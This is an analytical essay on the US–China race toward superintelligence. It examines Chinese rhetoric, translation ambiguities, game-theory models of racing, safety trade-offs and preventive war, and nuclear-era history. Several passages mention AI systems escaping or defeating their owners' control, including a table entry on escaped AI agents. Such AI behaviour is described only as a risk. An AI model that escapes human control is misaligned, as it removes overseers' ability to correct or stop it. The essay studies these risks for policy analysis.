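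Some Chinese companies explicitly name AGI as their goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company was heading towards AGI. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, made AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025, and that September he called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues list both Alibaba and Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence.

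Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is compatible with these statements, because he was writing about a race for geopolitical dominance and Wu was talking about the future of a company that sells cloud computing. This distinction may not reassure a rival government much, because if Alibaba did build a superintelligence, the Party could use it even if it had not planned it.

Chinese writers also use the language of a race. Zhou Li, in a September 2026 essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, describes an escalating "model race" and says that every major country sees AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of the future. He is pleased that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, and that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. But he describes many competitors, including French, German and Dutch companies, and no point at which the race ends. His pleasure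 at fourth place also suggests that he doesn't expect the winner to take everything.

The American government's main accusation is that China is catching up by copying. In a memorandum issued before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the White House's science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

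If the accusation is right, it shows determination to keep up with the best models. It is weak evidence of a rush to build superintelligence, because a model trained only on another model's answers will not easily surpass it. Large-scale distillation also supports the objection that rivals can imitate a leader. It would be more worrying if a Chinese company used distillation to catch up and then stopped publishing its work.

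### How far to trust the texts

Some of the disagreement comes from translation. The 2030 goal uses the word *zhuyao*, which can mean either "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles. English readers usually see the goal translated as becoming *the* primary centre of AI innovation, but the same words could mean *a* major centre. The rest of the plan makes China's ambition clear, but a country could be a major centre alongside others.

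The Politburo used a more significant phrase in April 2023, when it told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for AGI. The words also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover a system like ChatGPT, a major topic of discussion that spring. An analyst's choice of translation can therefore make the Politburo sound as though it had endorsed AGI or had only taken note of chatbots.

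The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When Xi speaks of AI's *anquan* risks, he could mean machines that disobey people, foreign spying, or information that threatens the Party's rule. "Controllable" is also ambiguous, because Chinese officials often use it for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Xi's phrase about keeping AI under *human* control is clearer, which is one reason to take it more seriously than the older slogans.

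Leaders can also hide their aims in public texts. China could pursue superintelligence in secret while its president talked about farm robots, and the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* would not mention the programme. This possibility deserves attention from intelligence agencies, but public silence about superintelligence can't count as evidence of a hidden race, because then nothing China published could count against one.

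A more ordinary reason for doubt is that China is behind in AI. A country that is behind benefits from shared technology, rules against monopoly and slower progress by the leading country, whether or not its own government thinks the winner takes all. Xi's appeals for openness are therefore weak evidence of what he believes, for the same reason that Trump's slogan is. They would be much stronger evidence if he kept making them after Chinese models took the lead.

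Chinese companies' statements are no easier to interpret. The companies need investors, engineers and official goodwill, and talking about "superintelligence" may help them get all three. The Party can also overrule them, as it showed in 2020 when regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba. Wu's aims for Alibaba are therefore not a statement of national policy, though officials have known about them for well over a year and evidently tolerated them.

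On this evidence, Chinese leaders want to lead in AI, or at least not to depend on anyone else for it. They have not publicly said that whoever leads in AI will rule everyone else, and their policies mostly fit a long economic contest. The *Qiushi* essay is the best reason to think this could be changing, because it brings the idea of an intelligence explosion into the Party's own journal.

### Did American words change Chinese ones?

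If the race narrative were self-fulfilling, Chinese leaders would adopt it after hearing it from Americans. The dates are some evidence of a weaker effect.

| Chinese statement | What came before it | Sign of a response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017: AI is a focus of international competition | White House reports on AI in late 2016 | Possible, but it predates most American talk of winning |
| October 2023: opposition to monopolies and exclusive groups | A year of American chip controls | Strong |
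| April 2025: rely on Chinese technology | New limits that month on Nvidia's sales to China | Likely, though self-reliance is an old theme |
| July 2025: AI must not be an "exclusive game" | Trump's AI Action Plan, three days earlier | Weak, because the conference was an annual event |
| November 2026: models may escape control | Escaped AI agents and the executives' call for a slowdown | Plausible, but to American accidents and warnings |
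| November 2026: Xinhua still writes "artificial intelligence" | Trump's "super intelligence" | None |

In late September the White House said that Xi had agreed with Trump to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's English report on their next meeting still used the old term.

Chip controls appear to have affected Chinese rhetoric far more than slogans did. Qing Yuan blames repeated unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs of countries for falling trust between the great powers. According to the essay, the loss of trust has made it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. China has an interest in blaming Washington, but the complaint is specific and consistent with what Chinese officials have said since 2023.

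American statements still matter because Chinese analysts use them to interpret the controls. A Fudan University analysis quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that it was "of utmost importance" for America to keep its lead, and cites an Anthropic report that warned of Chinese laboratories catching up through loopholes. It describes the whole American debate as following a "binary logic" of preserving dominance and stopping China from drawing level. Analysts in China can see statements by a government official and a private AI company as parts of one policy.

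A Chinese official who accepts that reading has good reason to stop depending on Americans, even without believing in a winner-take-all prize. The official only has to believe that Americans believe in one, or that they intend to hold China back for some other reason. By 2025, Chinese-made chips already accounted for more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China.

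## What theory predicts when leaders believe the prize is everything

A Chinese official who thinks the AI race is an American invention may still have good reason to join it, because holding back is dangerous if the Americans do race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much suspicion it takes to start a race.

### A race that neither side wants

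Suppose two states, A and B, must each choose between restraint and a race to superintelligence before seeing what the other has chosen. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Mutual restraint is stable, because a state that raced alone would get 5 instead of 6. It would be ahead, but it would have paid for the race, taken risks with safety and frightened its rival. Mutual racing is stable too, because a state that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 2. Game theorists call each outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

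Which outcome the states reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, A can expect:

- from restraint, 6*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 6*p*
- from racing, 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 6*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2, so A restrains only if *p* is at least 2/3. If A is 60 percent sure that B will show restraint, it expects a payoff of 3.6 from restraint and 3.8 from racing, so it races even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

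Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains this kind of situation with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay at his post only if he thinks the others will.

Now suppose both governments come to believe a winner-take-all claim and think a lone racer would get 9, although the true figure is still 5. Racing now seems worth 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* + 2, which is more than 6*p* whatever *p* is. Each government would race even if it were certain the other would hold back, so no promise or inspection could stop it. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they would have got 6 each if both had held back.

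The mistake has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to set out the case for racing before arguing against it. In its version, a state that races alone gets 4 and the state left behind gets 0, while each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. These payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order as the example with the false 9. People who disagree about which game describes AI therefore mostly disagree about the prize, and above all about whether winning alone would be better than neither side racing.

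Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI is closer to a stag hunt, because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. That is true of commercial software that designs drugs or answers letters, but not of lasting dominance over other states, which only one side can have. Their argument would therefore not persuade someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence.

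### Smaller exaggerations

A claim can do damage without making racing the best choice in every case. Let *R* be what each state gets from mutual restraint, *T* what a lone racer gets, *P* what each gets if both race, and *S* what the state left behind gets. As long as *R* is greater than *T* and *P* is greater than *S*, a state restrains only if its confidence in the other is at least

*p*\* = (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)].

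| What the state believes | Confidence it needs before it restrains |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 67% |
| A lone racer gets 5.5, not 5 | 80% |
| The state left behind gets −4, not 0 | 86% |
| The state left behind gets 1, not 0 | 50% |
| Each state gets 1, not 2, if both race | 50% |
| A lone racer gets 9, not 5 | No confidence is enough |

Frightening claims about losing can therefore do nearly as much harm as extravagant claims about winning. Andreessen's warning about Chinese dominance and Vance's about an "authoritarian master" mostly affect *S*. A leader who believed these warnings might race even without expecting to dominate other countries.

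Jervis notes that people can become more willing to cooperate when they have less to lose by being left behind. His example is a 1970s plan to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. The guarantee could have made them more likely to stay, because they would not have needed to rush out before their neighbours. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI with the loser might work similarly. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference could also reassure Beijing, if Beijing believed it.

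### How talk can start a race that nobody believes in

A leader's claim can start a race even if the other side rejects it. Suppose B knows that a lone racer would get only 5, and is 80 percent confident that A will hold back. B holds back too, because it expects 4.8 from restraint and 4.4 from racing. Then A's president announces that whoever wins AI wins everything.

B's analysts think the claim is nonsense, but they have to consider whether A's president believes it. They put the chance at one in four and assume that a believer would certainly race. Their confidence in A's restraint falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is below the 2/3 that B needs to hold back, so B races. When A finds out, it races too. This can happen even if nobody believes in the prize, including the president, as long as B thinks it likely enough that he does.

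Jervis describes the same process among the hunters. If one hunter says aloud that he doubts the others, they have more reason to fear that he will leave. They are then more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to leave too.

Officials can also forget that restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned that neither might build. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" has the same gap, because it assumes that somebody will win.

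### The vulnerability that leaders feel

The numbers in these examples represent what leaders believe, because leaders act on their beliefs. Jervis writes that decision makers respond to "the vulnerability they feel", which can differ from their actual situation. Two leaders who agree about a danger can still disagree about how much they would sacrifice to reduce it and how likely the rival is to cooperate. Americans who believed in the missile gap acted on a Soviet lead that did not exist.

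A state that believes it can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. During the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". People who say that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive are telling governments that they have no time to wait. If leaders accepted Fearon's argument that well-hidden nuclear forces would survive, they could be more patient.

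Secrecy makes waiting harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI companies whose newest systems become visible only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. Governments would face much the same temptation if laboratories kept their best models to themselves.

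Leaders who believe the next round will settle everything also lose one of the usual reasons to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, cheating is the rational choice. If the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, a player who cheats risks losing the other's cooperation later. They can then treat the game more like a stag hunt, in which each does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. Trade and arms control usually work this way, but leaders who expect no later rounds have no future cooperation to lose.

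According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's work, the severity of a security dilemma depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence and whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in other countries' software.

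### Enmity and safety

Leaders in a race also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can move faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

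A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* stands for enmity, and ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, each team balances the benefit of cutting corners against the risk. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than letting someone else win. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster of *ε*/*n*, since each team wins one time in *n*. Setting *se*/*μ* equal to 1/*n* gives

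*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

with complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams with *μ* = 1.

| Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity never makes anyone safer, though the percentages are not forecasts. A winner-take-all claim can raise enmity by making a rival's victory seem total, but only if people also think the rival would abuse its position. Most Canadians would presumably fear American dominance less than Chinese dominance, even if both were equally complete. Speakers who describe both a decisive prize and an evil rival therefore do more harm than those who mention only the prize.

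People have disagreed about how much enmity (*e*) is justified. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk, so his *e* was below 1 even in a war with Hitler. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies an *e* above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

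The table also shows that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable the teams are, which is awkward for anyone who wants more openness. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and a team that knows it is weak may gamble. Inspectors who check whether a state is racing at all could still help, but publishing exact rankings might not.

### When to strike first

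The next choice arises in a crisis. State A thinks that B is about to win the race, and considers preventive action such as sabotage or bombing data centres. The action costs *C* and is certain to work. If A does nothing, B wins with probability *q* and inflicts a loss *D*. A acts if the expected loss is greater than the cost:

*qD* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*D*.

If *C* is 60 and A believes *D* is 100, A acts only when it thinks B has more than a 60 percent chance of winning. If A's leaders become convinced that *D* is 200, the threshold falls to 30 percent, even if B is no closer to winning and its intentions have not changed.

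Suppose that *q* is 0.4 and that *D* is really 100. A would lose 40 on average by waiting. But A thinks it would lose 80, so it starts a conflict to prevent this, at a loss of 60. It would have avoided the conflict if it had known the true stakes.

B can make the same calculation. If A's leaders keep saying that losing would be the end of their country, B will conclude that they would attack early. B then has a reason to hide its programme, speed it up to get past the dangerous period, or strike first. If B would lose 80 in an attack by A, and could prevent the attack by striking first and losing 40, it would strike once it thought the chance of an attack was above one half. A can foresee this, which gives it even more reason not to wait. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about nuclear forces, where even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger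 in a crisis".

An attack on the United States or China risks nuclear retaliation, so *C* could be enormous. If *C* is greater than *D*, no value of *q* is high enough to justify an attack. A rational government would run a serious risk of nuclear war over AI only if it thought that losing the AI race was about as bad as nuclear war. Losing most technology rivalries would be nowhere near that bad, but a leader who believed the strongest winner-take-all claims might think that losing the AI race would be.

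Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt there would be a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps their estimate of *q* low. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They think war would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

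The greater danger may be a limited attack that its planners don't expect to escalate. Katzke and Futerman suggest that having conventional or cyber options could make a strike more likely, because the attacker would see less risk of full retaliation. In the model, these options reduce the *C* that leaders expect, but not necessarily the actual *C*.

### What the numbers leave out

Both models treat a country as one person who knows exactly what each outcome is worth. Real governments contain people who would gain from a race and others who would lose, and companies may do much of the racing without anyone's permission. The racing game also allows only two choices, although a state can speed up some research and limit the rest. Both models leave out other countries, including allies that might supply chips or restrain a partner.

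Preventive action may also fail. If it succeeds with probability *k*, the threshold for *q* becomes *C*/(*kD*), which is twice as high when the action has an even chance of success. Failed sabotage might persuade the rival to work faster and in secret, which would make it worse than doing nothing.

The most serious omission from the models is bargaining. In them, states act without negotiating, but two governments that can see a disaster coming can usually talk.

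### Why bargains fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments ever fight, given that war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 50 from war and B can expect 30, so both would do better with any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest.

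Fearon finds two good explanations for why governments might miss such a deal. One is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state may bluff to get a better deal, so a strong state can't prove its strength just by saying so, and better communication doesn't automatically solve this.

AI makes private information a bigger problem because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, foreigners can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles. A government also might not know that a rival had already broken into its command systems. Two countries could then go to war, each expecting to win.

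Fearon's other explanation is that states may be unable to convincingly promise to keep a deal. Suppose A is about to build an AI that will make its victory certain, and offers to leave B with 40 forever. B would get only 30 by fighting now, so it would do better to accept if A could be trusted. But once A has its AI, it could take everything by force, losing 10 in the war, so it would have no reason to leave B more than 10. If B ignores what it would enjoy in the meantime, it does better to fight now. If A could bind itself to keep its promise, its growing power would not be enough to cause the war.

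Commitment is probably the more important of the two problems for winner-take-all claims. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and gives more weight to commitment. If the winner will be free of all outside restraint, nobody can punish it for breaking earlier promises of good behaviour. Rivals therefore have less reason to trust those promises when they expect a more complete victory.

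American writing on AI may have made this problem worse. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's 2024 essay described "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Such language would make it hard to believe an American promise to leave the Chinese Communist Party in power.

### When talk is cheap and when it binds

In the racing game, promises of restraint are cheap talk. A state that plans to race gets 5 instead of 2 if its rival holds back, so it makes the same promise as a state that intends to keep it. The rival therefore learns very little from the promise.

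A state that plans to restrain itself has no reason to tell its rival that it is racing, because the rival might race in reply and leave it with a payoff of 0. A rival should therefore take hostile words more seriously than friendly ones, unless the speaker has another reason to sound hostile. American leaders often have one, since talk of a race helps them in domestic debates over data centres, regulation and budgets. Chinese analysts who know this can discount some of that talk.

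But a domestic audience can also hold leaders to their words. A president who has promised to win the race and then signs an agreement to slow down may lose votes or allies in Congress. Political scientists call this an audience cost. If it is 1.5 in the racing game, the president's payoff from restraint is 4.5 when the rival also restrains and −1.5 when the rival races. The payoffs from racing are 5 and 2, respectively. The president now does better by racing in either case, and so has the same incentives as a leader who believes the claim, even if he made it only to win an election.

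Audience costs can also support restraint. Suppose leaders promise not to race, and breaking the promise lowers their payoff by 1. A lone racer then gets 4, and each state gets 1 if both race. Leaders now need to be only 1/3 confident that the other state will show restraint before they do the same, down from 2/3.

Words bind a leader in this way only if the promise is specific enough for people to notice when the leader breaks it, and someone with the power to punish the leader cares. "Whoever wins AI wins" is too vague to bind a president, who could describe almost any agreement as a win. Even specific criticism may not be enough. In July 2025, Trump declared that America would win the race. When he decided that December to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee, Senator Elizabeth Warren and others accused him of "selling out" national security, according to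 Babic and Wong.

Chinese leaders do not face elections, but other senior Party members could punish them for a humiliating retreat. Foreigners would find it hard to judge that risk, so a public promise from Beijing might bind its leaders without convincing Washington.

Katzke and Futerman consider public statements a weak way to bind a state, and argue that no realistic commitment could change the payoffs enough when a country's survival is at stake. If they are right, audience costs matter most while leaders are still unsure how large the prize is, because a president convinced that second place meant ruin would accept losing an election to avoid it.

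### The self-fulfilling argument

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of having one. They wrote the paper within three months of Putin's remark in Yaroslavl. The risks they considered include cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, because companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead. They also looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation instead.

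Rendall and colleagues apply the worry about a self-fulfilling race narrative to the United States and China. Their argument starts from the premise that a race to superintelligence has not properly begun. They point to China's behaviour, and to Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either. If both countries are already racing in secret, the narrative is true and cannot be self-fulfilling.

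The next premise is that the race narrative changes what the American government does. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration cites the risk of losing ground when it argues against regulation. But the narrative may be only an excuse for what officials wanted anyway. Biggs raises the same doubt about Merton's example.

The argument then requires China to respond by racing. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to do so if the narrative takes hold. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, likewise argues that an us-versus-them account of AI wins government support but gives China an incentive to join the race. The 2/3 threshold applies at this step. China might still trust American restraint despite the slogans, or respond with something short of a race, such as making its own chips.

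Under Biggs's definition, a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if people also misread the result. Here, Americans would have to take China's new programme as proof that China had been racing all along. This seems the easiest premise to accept, because intelligence agencies would see the programme long before they could tell why it began.

The last premise is that the race would leave everyone worse off. Rendall and colleagues expect the race to take time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control, and that an American victory would be good for the world, could accept the rest of the argument and still want to race.

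The whole argument is less likely to be true than any one of its premises. If there were a 70 percent chance that the winner-take-all narrative changed American policy, a 70 percent chance that China raced in response, and a 70 percent chance that the result was harmful, the chance of all three would be about one in three, which is still a large risk.

A less demanding version of the theory does not require a decisive prize. A 2019 commentary in Foreign Affairs argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to use unsafe systems. A government can do that with ordinary military software. In a Cambridge collection of essays, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors warn that the accuracy of the arms-race account matters less than its power to make itself true by narrowing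 political choices.

### The case for stark warnings

Belief in a decisive prize could also be a reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly want to survive. They argue that under these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous, even for the likely winner.

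The first danger is war, since a rival that expected to lose everything would have good reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might avoid an attack. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the state would have no need to race them. It might hide its progress, but data centres, electricity use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

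Espionage doesn't solve the problem. The leader gains little by racing if rivals can steal its work, but rivals who can't steal it have more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. The argument for a decisive advantage usually depends on a sudden jump in ability, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene in time. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to find out whether safety methods still work. A system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat its owner's armed forces.

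Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the political system it was supposed to protect. If Americans built one to save democracy from China, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

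In another, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which Washington considers as bad as losing control. The United States goes ahead because that is the smaller risk. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would not build it.

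The two examples differ mainly in how dangerous racing is for the racer. Suppose that racing brings a total risk *r* of ruin from causes including war, loss of control and a coup, and that losing the race is certain ruin. If the survivors of a race are no better off than under mutual restraint, a state should hold back when its confidence that its rival will also hold back is at least 1 − *r*. A 10 percent risk requires 90 percent confidence, while a 60 percent risk requires only 40 percent. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on leaders believing in the danger as strongly as in the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also weighs the winner's advantage against the shared harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

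Leaders would still need a way to check that their rivals were holding back. Arms control is rare partly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a better candidate for inspection than AI in general, because it would not yet be part of the economy and would require enormous data centres that look different from ordinary ones. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

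A stark warning might also deter a rival. In the crisis model, B can respond to A's threshold of 30 percent by keeping its own chance of winning below that level. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of conflict could be "enforcement enough" for an agreement. But B will stop only if it thinks stopping will keep it safe. If A's leaders say they intend to win whatever B does, B gains nothing by holding back, and the warning gives it another reason to hurry.

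Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state can influence whether its opponent races. It could, for example, share safety research. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so such help can be sincere even between enemies. It is also more convincing than a speech, because the rival can test whether the method works.

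Warnings are therefore most likely to lead to an agreement when they make racing look dangerous to the racer. Amodei's call to slow down and the *Qiushi* essay both did this. In Doonbeg, however, Trump treated winning as everything and dismissed the dangers. A leader who agreed with him on both points would have strong reason to race, and Katzke and Futerman's argument would not give that leader a reason to stop.

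## What earlier weapons rivalries show about mistaken beliefs

In the models, a mistaken belief about the prize is enough to start a race. Historians can check whether this happens in practice, because they now have many of the secret papers from earlier weapons rivalries and can compare what leaders believed with what was true. They also have to ask what the leaders would have done had they known the truth, because even a large mistake mattered little if they would have acted much the same.

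### The fear of a German atomic bomb

The United States began the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable on the evidence. Scientists in Berlin had split uranium in 1938, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were extremely worried about what would follow, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The Germans had started uranium research two years before the Americans. When the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of reactor, the Germans quickly rebuilt it, according to HistoryNet.

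The American belief that Germany was ahead in developing an atomic bomb was wrong. In 1942 the German army gave up control of the research after judging that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the programme stayed small. According to the intelligence historian Houghton, American officials continued to believe that Germany was significantly ahead until their own investigators found otherwise in 1944.

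The investigators belonged to the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 they captured papers at the university in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later called the papers irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapon and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

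The Manhattan Project continued anyway. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the Americans would no longer have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it.

By then the project had other reasons to exist. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent well over a billion dollars, mostly on factories. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Shortly after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and removed a good part of the world's radium, without telling the Soviets.

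If Franklin Roosevelt had known the truth in 1942, he would probably have approved a smaller or slower programme, since the bomb might not have worked and the war left few engineers to spare. The bomb might then not have been ready before Japan surrendered. But Washington did have accurate beliefs in November 1944, so how it acted on them is known.

The case bears most directly on the claim that China is racing to superintelligence, which motivates American calls for an AI Manhattan Project. Supporters of such a programme can fairly say that Roosevelt was right to act on what he knew, and that waiting for proof would have been reckless if Germany had been ahead. Opponents can reply that a crash programme soon acquires contractors, sunk costs and new enemies. If Washington started one because of China, it might continue the programme even after discovering that China was not racing.

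### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. Those years came closer than any others to testing whether a country can rule the world if it alone has the most powerful weapon.

Some people expected the atomic bomb to give the United States great leverage over other countries. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in the summer of 1945, had told President Harry Truman that the bomb might let the United States dictate terms at the end of the war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic weapons.

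The American atomic bomb may have made Joseph Stalin more cautious, but it did not make him submit. He tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, backed a Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. When the United States flew in food and coal, he did not shoot down the aircraft, perhaps because of the bomb. He lifted the blockade after almost eleven months.

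One reason is that the monopoly gave the United States limited military power. Declassified figures put the American stockpile at 9 weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Bombers would have had to carry them through Soviet air defences, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The other reason is that Truman's government did not want such a war. It is hard to say which mattered more. A more ruthless government might have gained more from the monopoly, especially by 1949, so the episode is better evidence that a supreme weapon does not automatically bring world rule than that it never could.

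American leaders were most clearly mistaken about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Houghton writes that scientists, soldiers, intelligence officers and politicians mostly agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Stalin had put the work under a special committee within two weeks of the attack on Nagasaki, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had supplied him with the American design.

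An accurate belief could have made these years more dangerous. The Soviet Union was closer to a bomb than Truman's advisers thought. If they had known in 1946 that the American monopoly would last only three more years, they would probably have built bombs faster, and those who favoured preventive war would have had a deadline to point to. The truth about a rival can therefore increase alarm, although people who worry about exaggerated fears tend to assume it is calming.

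The American atomic monopoly is evidence against the idea that a short lead in a very powerful technology is enough for dominance. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months in AI could be decisive, but the United States led the Soviet Union by four years in atomic weapons and did not come close to ruling it. His defenders can answer that atomic bombs don't design better bombs, and that a superintelligence might easily find and disable a rival's programme, which nobody could do in 1946. In Bostrom's terms, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage. This answer supports the claim about superintelligence, but not the same claim when politicians make it about chips or AI in general.

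### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it put the first satellite into orbit. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, used both to his advantage. In November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei later recalled asking how he could say such things when the country had only two or three missiles. Khrushchev answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

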